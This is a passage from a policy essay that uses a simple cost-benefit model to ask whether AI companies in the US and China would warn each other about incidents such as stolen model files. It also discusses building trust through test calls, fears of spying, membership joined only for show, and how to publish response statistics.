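With $q = 0.04$, the left side falls from 44 to 36. Anthropic would still call if legal protection had cut $C$ to 30. If it thought the agency was as likely to copy the file as Alibaba was to contain the theft, the first term would be zero and Anthropic would not call. But if strangers can already download the file, the agency can probably get it without Anthropic's help, so $q$ is close to zero.

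### Whether practice would build trust

Regular test messages and small warnings could make a serious warning more likely to succeed, because Alibaba would know from experience that OpenAI's messages were accurate. This would raise $p$. The exchange would also give both companies something to lose by staying silent. If Alibaba discovered that OpenAI had hidden an accident, it might stop sending its own warnings. That possibility adds $dV$ to the left side of the formula, where $V$ is the value of those future warnings to OpenAI. In the starting case, with $d = 0.6$ and a gap of \$6 million, OpenAI would call if $V$ were more than \$10 million.

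Informal meetings offer some support for this idea. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has attended unofficial US-China talks on AI, reports that deeper conversations gradually help each side understand the other's real concerns. It also reports that the two sides mean different things by AI safety. Chinese participants mostly discussed chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while Americans discussed catastrophic risks and loss of control. These are one participant's impressions, and people who attend such talks are probably more open to cooperation than the average security manager.

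The main objection is that a company could answer every test call promptly, when little is at stake, while planning to exploit the first valuable warning it receives. Microsoft's program shows that long experience doesn't remove this danger. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement, and 13 years later it was investigating another suspected leak. But the program survived both episodes, so a breach by one member need not end cooperation with everyone.

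Both sides also fear spying. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts worry that joint safety tests could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. American officials had a similar reaction when a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos at the Singapore meeting. A monthly test message with a time and a reference number would give a spy very little. The risk grows if the companies discuss how they detect runaway agents or why a drill went badly, so they should keep those conversations out of the emergency arrangement.

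Some companies might join mainly for the publicity. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. A photograph of American and Chinese executives exchanging phone numbers would make their companies look responsible even if nobody answered the phones. To make it harder to join only for show, the companies could publish the number of test calls each year, the share answered and the typical response time. Each call would leave a record at both companies, so neither could easily invent the figures.

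Publishing results by company might scare off Chinese participants. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts fear that a later American government could use any arrangement China accepts as evidence that China is "non-transparent" or "non-compliant," and a table of unanswered calls would be easy to use that way. Publishing only combined totals would avoid this. The public would not learn which company never answered, but the companies that had called it would know.
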